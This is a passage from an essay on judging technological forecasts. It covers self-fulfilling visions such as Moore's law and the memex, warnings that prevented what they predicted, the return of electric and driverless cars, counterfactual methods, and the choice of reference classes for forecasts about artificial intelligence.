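It is much harder to show that the roadmap caused the acceleration. Flamm points out that Korean and Taiwanese producers were putting growing pressure on American firms at the same time. He thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating research from the effect of announcing a faster schedule, which gave suppliers a reason to expect one. The 1999 roadmap provides a partial test because it called for a return to a slower cycle. Firms ignored it and introduced the 130 nm generation two years after the previous one. If the roadmaps had set the pace, the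 industry should have slowed down. It seems more likely that they helped firms agree on what they needed to develop, while competition determined how fast firms developed it.

Moore's law also owes part of its reputation to revision. Mollick (2006) notes that people regard it as the premier example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and finds this curiously at odds with its actual performance. Moore lengthened the doubling period in 1975, and the industry later settled on eighteen months. Because people adjusted the prediction to fit the results, its accuracy is weaker evidence that it influenced the industry.

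A writer in the trade magazine Bits&Chips goes further and calls the trend inevitable, because solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing became cheaper in a similar way. These examples suggest that chips would have become cheaper without Moore's prediction. But some of those fields also had targets, such as the American programme's goal of sequencing a human genome for 1,000 dollars, so they don't clearly show progress without a vision.

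Belief in Moore's Law could not keep up the pace of chip improvement indefinitely. Intel had planned to sell 10 nm chips by about 2016 but did not make them in volume until 2019, and the last international roadmap in the series came out in 2016. Planners should also hesitate to treat chips as typical of other technologies. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls Moore's Law a "magnificent exception" among technological predictions, because innovators are usually bad at managing expectations.

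### The memex and its readers

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, published an essay in the Atlantic Monthly about an imaginary desk called the memex. It would store its owner's books and letters on microfilm and project them onto screens. The owner could link any two items and build "trails" of linked items to share with other people.

Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, call Bush's essay stunning in its prescience and credit him with describing the personal computer, hypertext, digital imaging and search engines. The online glossary entry *Sociology of Expectations* suggests instead that the essay looks as if it predicted the internet partly because it inspired the people who built it. Both explanations claim too much. Bush's desk resembles the later technology mainly in its linked documents. It was a mechanical device for microfilm, neither digital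 nor networked, and the engineers who designed the internet's way of moving data did not get it from him.

Several designers of linked documents cited Bush. Douglas Engelbart read his essay in the Philippines in 1945 while serving in the US Navy. Engelbart's 1962 report on using computers to extend human thinking quoted it at length, and in 1968 he demonstrated a working system with links between documents. Ted Nelson introduced the word "hypertext" in a 1965 paper that also discussed the memex.

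Their testimony is weaker evidence than it first appears. Engelbart wrote to Bush in 1962 that he had come across the essay again a few years earlier and been startled by how closely his own aims matched it. He thought it had probably influenced him, but he had developed those aims without having the essay in mind, so he could not be sure. J. C. R. Licklider, a defence research official and early funder of Engelbart, admitted in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that he had read Bush only after a colleague noticed that the essay was missing from his references. He believed its ideas had reached him through other researchers. Tim Berners-Lee later wrote that he had not known of Bush's idea when he began thinking about what became the World Wide Web.

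If Berners-Lee could arrive at linked documents without reading Bush, the chance that somebody would do so was probably high by the 1980s, even without Bush's essay. Berners-Lee was not entirely independent of earlier work, though, because his 1989 proposal used Nelson's word "hypertext". Bush's essay probably gave researchers a common aim and some confidence in it, and may have led to hypertext some years sooner, though none of them tried to build the microfilm desk it described.

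### Had ubiquitous computing already arrived?

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, described "ubiquitous computing" in Scientific American in 1991. He imagined rooms with a hundred or more tiny computers called tabs, ten or twenty page-sized pads and one or two wall-sized boards, which people would use without noticing them. He expected this to become the main way of using computers over the following twenty years.

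The article helped create the field of ubiquitous computing. Bell and Dourish (2006), in *Yesterday's tomorrows*, write that a common vision held the field together, whereas researchers in most of computer science build on earlier results. Reeves (2012) also considers the early visions instrumental to the field. So the vision influenced what researchers worked on.

In *Yesterday's tomorrows*, Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist then working at Intel, and Paul Dourish, a computer scientist, asked why researchers still placed ubiquitous computing in the future fifteen years after Weiser's article. They argued that it had already arrived in places such as Singapore and South Korea, where most people used mobile phones and fast networks every day. According to a passage quoted in Experientia's *Ubiquitous computing is messy*, researchers had failed to notice partly because they expected "seamless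 interoperation and homogeneity". People actually had a mixture of devices and networks that often did not work together. Bell and Dourish also argued that placing a vision in the near future lets researchers avoid responsibility for the present.

Weiser's vision has come partly true. Smartphones are about the size of his larger tabs, and tablets resemble his pads. But he wanted pads to lie around like scrap paper, belonging to nobody, whereas people now guard their phones and look at them all day. There is little evidence that his article caused this outcome. Telephone companies had more than two billion mobile phone subscriptions by 2006, which they had won by selling calls and text messages to people who had never heard of Weiser.

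Bell and Dourish's case shows a drawback of influential visions that scoring would not reveal. The picture of a tidy future led specialists to overlook the untidy version around them. In *Divining a Digital Future*, Dourish and Bell later called the vision a myth, meaning a story that gives a field its direction, not a falsehood.

### Films, novels and defence planners

Fiction also gives engineers ideas and helps them get funding, and this influence is separate from the accuracy that Arb Research scored. David Kirby, who studies science in film, coined the term *diegetic prototype* for a device that works within a film's story. The audience sees the device working, a character who needs it, and other characters treating it as normal. A real prototype can seldom show all of this, because it may break down and is not yet part of everyday life.

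Kirby's best-known example is *Minority Report* (2002), in which a detective moves images around a screen with hand gestures. John Underkoffler, a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the interface and a consistent set of gestures for it. He then co-founded Oblong Industries to sell a working version. Underkoffler had already worked on related interfaces in the laboratory, so the film publicised existing research rather than foreseeing it. The film helped to launch the company, but most people still use keyboards, mice and touchscreens.

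Designers' own references to science fiction are less reliable evidence of influence. According to a popular story, the communicator in *Star Trek* inspired Martin Cooper, who led the development of Motorola's first hand-held mobile phone. Cooper later said the inspiration was the wrist radio in the comic strip *Dick Tracy*. Either way, Motorola had made portable radios for decades and wanted to beat AT&T, which is enough to explain why it built the phone.

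In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic war. The following year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy. He patented the idea and had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret because, he later explained, he knew from Wells what the discovery could mean. The novel influenced how Szilard handled his idea, though it did not supply the physics.

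Some states now commission fiction for planning. In 2019 France's Defence Innovation Agency set up the Red Team, a group of about ten science-fiction writers and illustrators who imagined threats the country might face between 2030 and 2060. One published scenario concerns a nation of pirates and people displaced by climate change. The agency kept other scenarios secret, and the programme ended in 2023. The defence ministry has not published a list of decisions influenced by the programme, so outsiders cannot tell whether the stories altered any plans or mainly brought good publicity. The ministry could have found out by giving the stories to a random selection of its planning teams and comparing the results.

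### Telling a cause from a forecast

Timing can rule out some claims of influence. Moore based his 1965 prediction on seven years of data, so it may have helped the growth in components per chip continue, but it could not have started that growth. Similarly, a vision can have inspired a person's work only if they encountered it before doing the work.

Citations show that someone knew of a vision, though people sometimes cite a famous predecessor out of courtesy or to make their work look respectable. Knowing the outcome also changes how people remember events, so documents written beforehand are better evidence than later interviews. Engelbart's 1962 letter came six years before his demonstration, whereas Cooper's remarks about fiction came decades after the mobile phone. Budgets and meeting minutes are better still because they can show what changed.

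The most useful test is to look for visions that had similar backing and failed. Joly and Le Renard's French cases allow a rough comparison. After the war the government planned to raise the area under maize from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares between 1948 and 1952, and yields from 1.5 to 2 tonnes a hectare. It promoted hybrid maize, a cross between selected lines that gives larger harvests. American aid paid for the first imported seed, and the state supported prices and organised village contests between hybrids and traditional varieties. Farmers who adopted the hybrids early made money, their neighbours copied them, and production rose far beyond the planners' expectations.

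The breeder reactor also had strong state support. Its developers opened an experimental reactor in 1967, and a 250-megawatt demonstration reactor, Phénix, reached full power in 1974, before its British rival. In 1976 the government approved a much larger one, Superphénix, although officials who compared costs had already concluded that ordinary reactors were cheaper. Before Superphénix was complete, its supporters had begun to call it an early prototype. The government reclassified it as a research reactor in 1994 and announced its closure in 1997.

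Joly and Le Renard attribute much of a promise's fate to when it was made, because the post-war French believed in progress and later generations doubted it. This fits their case of genetically modified maize. Large companies promoted it in the 1990s, but farmers, shoppers and supermarkets opposed it after the "mad cow" crisis of 1996 and blocked its spread in France. But the period can't explain why hybrid maize succeeded and the breeder reactor failed, since both promises date from the post-war years. Early users of hybrid maize could see a profit within a season or two, while the reactor's customers could see a cheaper alternative, which may explain the difference. This explanation is tentative, because Joly and Le Renard studied only four cases and did not select them for a strict comparison.

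Technologies can also spread without much of a vision. In the 1980s industrial robots dominated public discussion of factory automation, but programmable logic controllers, the computers that switch machines on and off in sequence, arguably changed factories more. Promotion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. It probably matters most when several workable options compete, or when many firms have to invest at the same time, as in the chip industry. Someone scoring past forecasts can allow for this influence by separating forecasters who controlled budgets from those who did not. If only the first group did well, its record would be poor evidence of foresight.

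### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, a simple scoring method counts the warning as a false forecast. It is fairer to treat the warning as a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. To score that claim, someone has to estimate P₀, the probability that the disaster would have happened without the warning.

Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could deplete the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists modelled a world in which production of these gases had kept growing, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. The warning was sound, and government action prevented the disaster.

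The warnings of widespread computer failures on 1 January 2000 are harder to judge. Rejeski and Olson write that the world held its breath "and nothing happened", but programmers had already repaired many faults. Countries that spent much less on repairs, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, so the warnings probably exaggerated the danger. The comparison is imperfect because those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs international suppliers had made for everyone.

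Fiction can draw attention to a warning that specialists have already given. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, warned that outsiders could break into shared computers. Ware later advised the screenwriters for *WarGames* (1983), a film in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war from his bedroom. President Reagan watched the film and asked his senior military adviser whether such a thing could happen. The adviser reported that the problem was much worse, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

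Warnings can also attract support for what they warn against. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about disruption and artificial intelligence have done so well in the media. An investor who hears that a technology will destroy whole industries may conclude that it is powerful. Δ could therefore be positive for such a warning, whatever its author intended.

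When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning did not necessarily prevent it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but not on that scale, largely because harvests grew quickly. Ehrlich's book was not the reason for India's larger wheat crops, because India had imported 18,000 tonnes of high-yielding Mexican seed in 1966, two years before the book came out.

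## Abandoned and returning futures

An event that doesn't happen by its forecast date may still happen later. Video calling became common decades after AT&T gave up on the Picturephone. Whether to forget an abandoned vision or watch for it to become practical depends on why it failed.

### Impossible, outcompeted or only early

A vision was *impossible* if nobody at the time could have made it work at any price. A planner can test this by listing the parts it needed and asking whether anyone could then have made each one. The historian Gijs Mom's study of the early electric car's "failure", *Das ‚Scheitern‘ des frühen Elektromobils (1895-1925)* (1997), gives the example of a diesel car around 1900. People could wish for one, and a few worked on it, but the diesel engines of the day made it impossible. Mercedes-Benz put one on sale in 1936. A judgment of "impossible" therefore needs a date,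 unless the obstacle is a fact of nature, as it was for hurricane seeding.

A vision was *outcompeted* if it worked and some people paid for it, but most buyers chose a rival. The test is to identify what the buyers who stayed with it had that others lacked. American firms ran about 12,000 electric lorries at the time of the First World War, mainly breweries, department stores, laundries and delivery companies in big cities. These firms had enough vehicles to justify a charging station and trained staff. Small firms had too few, and Mom reports that they preferred to risk a less reliable petrol lorry.

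A vision was merely early if it failed for lack of something that arrived later. A planner can test this by naming the missing thing, finding a time or place where people had it, and checking whether the vision succeeded there. If the planner doesn't name the missing thing, any failed vision can be called early, and the claim can't be disproved.

The electric cab passes this test. Between 1896 and 1900, companies tried electric cabs in London, Paris and several American cities, and all these ventures failed. The lead plates in the batteries could not withstand rough paving and constant use, and the rubber tyres were expensive. These cabs were about ten years early. From 1909 to 1926, a company in Amsterdam ran about 80 electric cabs, with more reliable batteries and specialists to maintain them.

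An electric car for touring the countryside, by contrast, was impossible at the time because no battery allowed both speed and range. In France an electric car was the first car to pass 100 kilometres an hour. Another covered 307 kilometres on one charge in 1901, but only by going slowly with an unrealistic weight of batteries. Mom concludes that it makes no sense to speak of "the failure" of the electric car, and a planner's record should likewise have a separate entry for each use.

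An early vision of a technology can also take a long time to come true. The historian David Kirsch, quoted by Rhodes (2014) in *Car Wars*, thinks leading engineers in 1900 would have said they only needed a battery breakthrough to have electric cars everywhere. They would have been right that batteries were the obstacle to touring, but overcoming it took about a century.

### Four questions about one car

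Bendor and colleagues describe four ways of asking "what if". *Forecasting*, in their broad sense, starts from the present and explores what could follow from some development. *Backcasting* starts from a future that people want and works back to the present to find what would have to happen. *Recasting* involves imagining that a past event went differently and tracing the present and future that could have followed. *Pastcasting* starts from a present that people would have preferred and works back to the events that would have produced it. Forecasting and recasting explore the many possible outcomes of one event, while backcasting and pastcasting look for the many paths to one outcome.

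| Approach | Question | Asked about electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | If this happened, what would follow? | If electric cars became common, what would change for factories, roads and drivers? |
| Backcasting | If we want this result, what needs to happen? | If we want most vehicles to be electric, what needs to happen? |
| Recasting | If this had happened, what could have followed? | If electric cars had become dominant, what could cities look like now? |
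| Pastcasting | If we wanted this result today, what would have had to happen that did not? | If we wanted electric cars to be normal by now, what would have had to happen? |

The words "recasting" and "pastcasting" come from a 2017 article on software for town planning by Brian Deal and colleagues, who used them in a narrower sense. In recasting, they run a computer model from an old starting date and compare its results with what happened. In pastcasting, they look for the point at which a town's growth departed from its plan.

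Asking what would follow if an abandoned technology returned is useful even to people who don't expect it to. Bill Reinert, a retired Toyota manager quoted by Rhodes, predicted that the market for electric cars would remain small. Kirsch had also asked whether the electric car could escape its history, and his answer was a definite "no", according to *Distant dream*, a review of his book in Down To Earth. Battery prices then fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, and by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. A power company would have been better prepared had it asked in 2014 what would follow if the forecasts of a small market were wrong.

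Backcasting can be simple arithmetic. If every car on the road is to be electric by 2050, and a new petrol car stays in use for about 20 years, the last one has to be sold around 2030. A government that plans to end petrol car sales in 2040 will miss the 2050 goal unless it also pays people to scrap cars early.

The best worked example of recasting is an economic model. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) used data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models to estimate what made manufacturers choose petrol, steam or electricity. They found that the slow spread of electricity supply was a key influence. They then modelled what would have happened if the grid had spread at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that with a grid 20 years earlier, electric cars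 might have reached 68 to 79 per cent of the market. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen call a mixed system most plausible, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars stronger in the countryside.

This shows how much the grid mattered in their model, but nobody could have made that past happen. The first public power stations opened in 1882, and moving the whole history back 20 years would put them in 1862, before engineers had a practical generator.

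### Rules for changing the past

A counterfactual, a story about what would have happened if something had been different, teaches more when its author follows some rules. One is to change as little as possible. In 1996 Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin recommended a "minimal rewrite" of the record. Another is to stay within what people could have done at the time. The historian Niall Ferguson was stricter, and in 1997 wanted to admit only alternatives that contemporaries are known to have considered. The author should also trace each cause to its effect, because every added step makes the story less likely. If p₁ is the chance of the first step and each later p is the chance of a step given those before it, the chance of the whole story is

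P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five steps that each have an 80 per cent chance give a story with a chance of only 33 per cent.

These rules require an accurate starting point, and the usual one for electric cars is wrong. The American census of 1900 counted 1,681 steam, 1,575 electric and 936 petrol vehicles, which makes petrol appear to be well behind. Kirsch and Mom (2002), in *Visions of Transportation*, call these figures "deeply flawed". They include about 850 cabs of the Electric Vehicle Company, which planned to run electric cabs nationwide. Without the cabs, about 725 electric vehicles remain, so petrol was already ahead among private buyers, and no accident after 1900 could have taken the lead from the private electric car.

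A slower expansion by the Electric Vehicle Company is a more plausible turning point. Its financiers spoke of 8,000 or more cabs and neglected the batteries in pursuit of quick profits. They could have built up one city at a time and waited for the better battery that arrived in 1902. Profitable cabs would probably have encouraged other cities to adopt them and paid for more charging stations. There is less reason to think that private electric cars would have followed. The early motorists were mostly rich men who wanted to race, tour and tinker, and one of them, T. G. Chambers, wrote in 1907 that driving an electric carriage was "far too simple and too unexciting to be attractive".

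Other city governments could also have banned petrol cabs, as Hamburg and Bremen did, and the likely result is again more electric fleets. A public programme to extend the grid was possible too, since Ontario set up a public power commission in 1906, but by then petrol cars had a firm lead. Mom also thinks the limited grid held back electric lorries less than small firms' reluctance to pay for chargers and trained staff. This doesn't necessarily contradict Taalbi and Nielsen, who studied passenger cars.

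Recasting can also show that a popular explanation is weak. Rhodes quotes a museum curator who calls the electric starter, which Cadillac introduced in 1912, the last nail in the electric car's coffin. But introducing it ten years later would have changed little, because Ford's Model T had no electric starter until 1919, and by then the private electric car had almost disappeared. Mom argues that the starter matters because it is one of the ways electric vehicles improved the petrol cars that replaced them. Petrol cars took the starter from partly electric vehicles, and copied the closed body and stronger tyres of electric cars.

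Mom's evidence also allows a short pastcasting exercise, starting from a preferred present in which city traffic has been electric for a century. To reach it, someone would have had to sell charging and battery care to small firms as a service, so that they didn't have to buy the equipment themselves. American power companies were the obvious sellers, and in 1910 they helped to found an association to promote electric vehicles. But it concentrated on large fleets and could not even persuade all its own members. The employees who bought the power companies' vehicles often took them home at weekends and preferred petrol. A planner electrifying a fleet today could check whether the people who choose the vehicles also drive them for pleasure.

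### The historians' objection

Many historians distrust such stories. E. H. Carr dismissed them as a parlour game, and Richard Evans argued in *Altered Pasts* that too little constrains them. Once an author has changed one event, many others could also have gone differently, yet the author usually follows a single path to a chosen ending. The objection is especially strong against pastcasting, which starts from a desired present.

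The best reply is that historians cannot explain anything without counterfactuals. Saying that weak batteries ruined the Paris cabs implies that the cabs would have done better with stronger ones. Historians can test that claim against Amsterdam, where the cabs had stronger batteries and lasted. They have fewer such comparisons the further a counterfactual moves from the event it changes, so Evans's objection still holds against a detailed account of what America would look like today.

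Bendor and colleagues defend the practice mainly for the questions that an altered past raises, and they leave plausibility largely to historians. They quote the literary scholar Christopher Prendergast, who wrote that whatever the historical world is made of, "it isn't reinforced concrete". Their approach suits a workshop meant to loosen people's assumptions, but anyone who wants to learn what caused a failure needs the rules as well.

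The approach has had few trials. Those of recasting include a study of what would have happened if the world had contained only half as much oil. The designer Ann Light gives people miniature globes, each containing a changed past event, and asks them to describe a better present that grew out of it. Deal's team said it had used pastcasting but did not explain how, and Bendor and colleagues had found no complete application when they published in 2021. Their article is conceptual and offers no evidence that either method leads to better plans.

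### The driverless car comes back

General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair showed visitors a huge model of America in 1960. Its designer, Norman Bel Geddes, imagined motorways on which radio control would keep cars a safe distance apart. In the 1950s General Motors and the electronics company RCA made cars follow wires buried in test roads, but American drivers still steered their own cars in 1960.

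The idea returned in 1991, when Congress ordered work on an automated highway. It authorised 650 million dollars over six years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was*. The government enlisted nine organisations from industry and universities to develop a "hands-off, feet-off" system, according to Menzies in *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*. In August 1997 they showed it to the public in San Diego. Laser Focus World's *Cars drive themselves at automated highway demo* describes a 7.5-mile track on which a line of cars steered themselves using magnetic nails.

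The demonstration worked, but the government dropped the project. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Vehicle-Highway Automation Research Update* explains that the department was leaving the consortium in 1998 to work on driver warnings and assistance that it could introduce sooner. The automated highway was therefore possible, but it lost out to systems that were easier to adopt. Drivers had little reason to buy special cars until the roads were ready, and governments had little reason to rebuild roads for cars that nobody owned. A warning system, by contrast, is useful to the first person who buys it.

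Another line of work began in 2004, when the American military research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles. None got further than about seven miles, but a year later five finished the course. The journalist Alex Davies told Streetsblog (2021) that many people in the industry traced their careers to that first race. Google then started its own project, and by September 2013 its cars had driven 500,000 miles without a crash (Hendrickson and Caldwell, 2019).

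Google's project became the company Waymo, which now sells driverless taxi rides. The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and expanded further in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Other companies, including Baidu in China, run similar services.

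The most important change between these attempts was that guidance moved from the road into the car. The test cars of the 1950s followed buried wires, and the line of cars shown in 1997 followed magnets, though other vehicles at the San Diego demonstration already steered by camera. Waymo's cars carry their own sensors, computers and maps, so the company can open in one district without asking the city to rebuild its streets. Waymo also sells rides instead of cars and maintains its electric fleet in its own depots, which revives much of the Electric Vehicle Company's plan from around 1900. Kirsch and Mom argue that the collapse of that company was partly a victory for individual ownership over transport as a service.

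The promise of easier traffic has changed much less. Government Technology reported in the 1990s that automated highways might fit up to three times as many cars onto existing roads. Resilience, reviewing Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, describes how the car industry has promised relief from congestion again and again since Futurama. Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles Waymo's cars now drive in California carry no passenger. If e is the empty share, each mile with a passenger requires

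1 / (1 − e)

miles of driving, which is almost two. Taxis with human drivers also run empty for much of the day, but a robotaxi ride that replaces a trip in someone's own car adds traffic.

The automated highway programme of the 1990s aimed for public use by 2020. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, on roads with no magnets in them. A scorer would still have to mark the goal as failed, because it specified automated highways rather than driverless cars. Someone judging in 1998 whether the driverless car was simply ahead of its time would have had to identify what it lacked, which was a computer that could recognise other road users from a moving car. Research on that was already under way. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University car, using a camera to follow the road, had steered itself for 98 per cent of a trip across the United States.

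## Whether the record applies to a new technology

Anyone who uses the history of the driverless car to judge a new technology assumes that the new one will turn out in a similar way. Written out, the reasoning has three steps:

- A share R of past visions of kind K came true.
- The new vision is also of kind K.
- So the new vision has a chance of about R of coming true.

R depends on which visions someone collected and when they scored them. A new vision also belongs to several kinds, each of which may have a different R. R is a sensible estimate only for someone who knows nothing else about the new vision, such as whether it rests on better methods than earlier visions did.

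Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are a hard test of this argument. Karnofsky and Luu disagree about how well past futurists did, but both have drawn conclusions about AI from the futurists' record. Some of the oldest AI forecasts came true only decades after their deadlines.

### The predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. It was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form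 of computer programs or of qualitative statements "about the characteristics of computer programs". The version quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) omits those last six words. Without them the prediction could hardly fail, because most psychological theories were already qualitative statements.

Simon and Newell had some evidence. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that proved theorems. Other programs played a fair game of draughts and designed small electric motors. Simon admitted in the speech that such examples were "still very few".

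Ten years later no computer was close to the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Mullins's 30 per cent rule would have allowed an error of three years. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, since the event took forty years instead of ten. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

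The date of the theorem depends on what "discover and prove" and "important" mean. A scorer could choose any of these three events:

| Event | Year | Years late | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the four-colour theorem, with a computer checking about 1,500 cases | 1976 | 9 | People devised the proof |
| Proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, by the program EQP | 1996 | 29 | Specialised result; a person had stated it |
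| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by a mathematician working with the AI model Claude | 2026 | 59 | Riemann had stated it in 1859 |

*Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton's review of the field in the early 2000s, found that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Colton did credit computers with proofs of well-known results, so he required the machine to find the statement as well as the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of the prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. According to Williams, the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians had confirmed it with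 several checking programs by the next day. It would fail Colton's strict test because the hypothesis was already known, but it is a clear success if the machine only has to find the proof.

Neither the chess prediction nor the theorem prediction had come true by 1970. By the end of 2026 both had, at least on the looser reading, but both were late. The share of a set of forecasts that has come true can only rise over time, whereas the share that came true on time is fixed once the deadlines have passed. R can therefore be either of two numbers, and a planner has to decide which one suits the decision. For example, a researcher choosing a career in 1957 could have relied on Simon and Newell's optimism, but an investor who needed a return by 1967 could not.

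Their broadest claim, which had no firm date, was that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist judged in 2020 that this was still a considerable distance away, but warned that the excessive optimism of 1957 does not prove similar optimism today unfounded.

### Which past cases count

A new case's *reference class* is the set of past cases it is judged to resemble. Forecasts about AI fit into many classes. If they are forecasts about computing, Albright's study suggests that about 80 per cent will come true. If they are forecasts about how technology will change the economy and culture, Arb's data suggest 35 per cent. If they are the opinions of an expert panel, Mullins's data suggest 16 per cent. These figures come from different scoring rules, so the gaps between them are only rough, but the choice of class clearly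 affects the estimate more than careful arithmetic afterwards.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowing has a cost, because it leaves fewer cases. If n independent forecasts had a success rate of R, the uncertainty in that rate is roughly

±2 √(R(1 − R)/n)

A rate of 50 per cent is uncertain by 5 percentage points if it comes from 400 forecasts and by 22 points if it comes from 20. The true uncertainty is usually larger because forecasts in a class often share an author or an assumption.

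In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used past failures to argue that progress would be slow. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between 10 and 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. The paper lists 31 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive and marks 27 as too optimistic, the earliest from 1940. Seven of the 27 came from the head of Tesla, who kept moving his date, so the failures are not all independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assumed that many of the forecasts meant widespread use, and acknowledged that pilot taxi services might make some of them true.

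They combined such evidence with estimated probabilities for a chain of ten conditions. They put the chance of finding the necessary algorithms at 60 per cent, of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people at 40 per cent, and of getting running costs below 25 dollars an hour at 16 per cent. The product of all ten is 0.4 per cent. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that every step is necessary and that they estimated each one assuming the earlier ones had happened. Much of the result comes from the three estimates above. Raising each of them to 90 per cent and leaving the other seven alone gives about 7.6 per cent, nineteen times as high.

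The same paper also lists cases in which sceptics were wrong, such as experts who declared flight impossible and a 1920 New York Times editorial that denied rockets could work in space. From these errors Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that forecasters should avoid extreme confidence. Their estimate of below 1 per cent fits that advice badly, though they would answer that the contest's criteria were extremely demanding.

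In *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser gave his impression that educated opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become technically possible, and that futurists did better on that question but were often too optimistic about dates. He wished for a systematic survey. Someone who compares a forecast about AI with the opinions of past elites will therefore suspect that it is too cautious, while someone who compares it with the forecasts of past futurists will suspect that its dates are too early.

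### Listing likenesses and differences

In Smithsonian Magazine, Sterling called historical analogy "dangerously seductive" because people are deeply attached to the apparent stability of the past. He added that people's beliefs about the past are hardly more reliable than their forecasts. An analogy can therefore fail because the two cases differ or because the planner is wrong about the old one.

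*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, advises officials to write down how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before they rely on the analogy. One of its examples is from 1976, when a soldier in New Jersey died of a swine flu that scientists thought was related to the pandemic strain of 1918. President Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but no pandemic came. A written comparison would have listed the virus's apparent link to the 1918 strain as a similarity, and the fact that it had not spread beyond one army base as a difference.

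The following list compares the forecast that AI will soon write software without human engineers to the past case of driverless cars around 2016.

| | Driverless cars, about 2016 | AI software engineers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Many forecasters had a product to sell | So do many forecasters now |
| Likeness | Cars drove well in demonstrations and badly in rare situations | Programs that impress on tests can still fail on unusual jobs |
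| Difference | Learning from a mistake took real driving, and a mistake could kill | A program can often be tested in seconds without risk |
| Difference | Each new city needed vehicles and mapping | A firm can run more copies on rented computers |
| Difference | Cars did not help to design better cars | AI already helps to write the next AI |

A difference matters if it removes the cause of the old delay, so counting the rows would be a mistake. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders identify a likely cause. They explain that the game-playing program AlphaZero could practise 44 million games in nine hours, while companies that train cars need fleets, billions of dollars and years. The analogy with driving should then hold for work where mistakes are slow or expensive to discover, such as running a hospital ward or choosing a decade-long research programme. It is much weaker for programs and formal proofs,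 which a computer can check, including the Riemann proof written in Lean.

People who like an analogy will still find it easier to list the similarities than the differences. A planner can reduce this bias by asking someone who rejects the analogy to list the differences.

### Is a passable record enough?

Karnofsky wanted to defend the claim that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested testing such claims by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future. After reading the scores, Karnofsky called the "Big Three" writers collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He accepted that old forecasters were overconfident, but not that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

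He then argued that current AI forecasts should do better than those of the three writers, who mostly guessed without much study. AI forecasters could draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, and many had trained themselves to attach accurate probabilities to their beliefs. Even if none of this helped, he thought a forecast with Asimov's hit rate, or even Heinlein's, would be good enough to take seriously.

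His last step is sound, since an event this large deserves attention even at modest odds, but it gives little help with deadlines or budgets. The hit rate for all of a writer's predictions is a poor guide to the bold ones, and the claim about this century is very bold. On difficult predictions, Heinlein's hit rate was 6 per cent and Asimov's was 48 per cent, so their difficult predictions don't justify equal spending.

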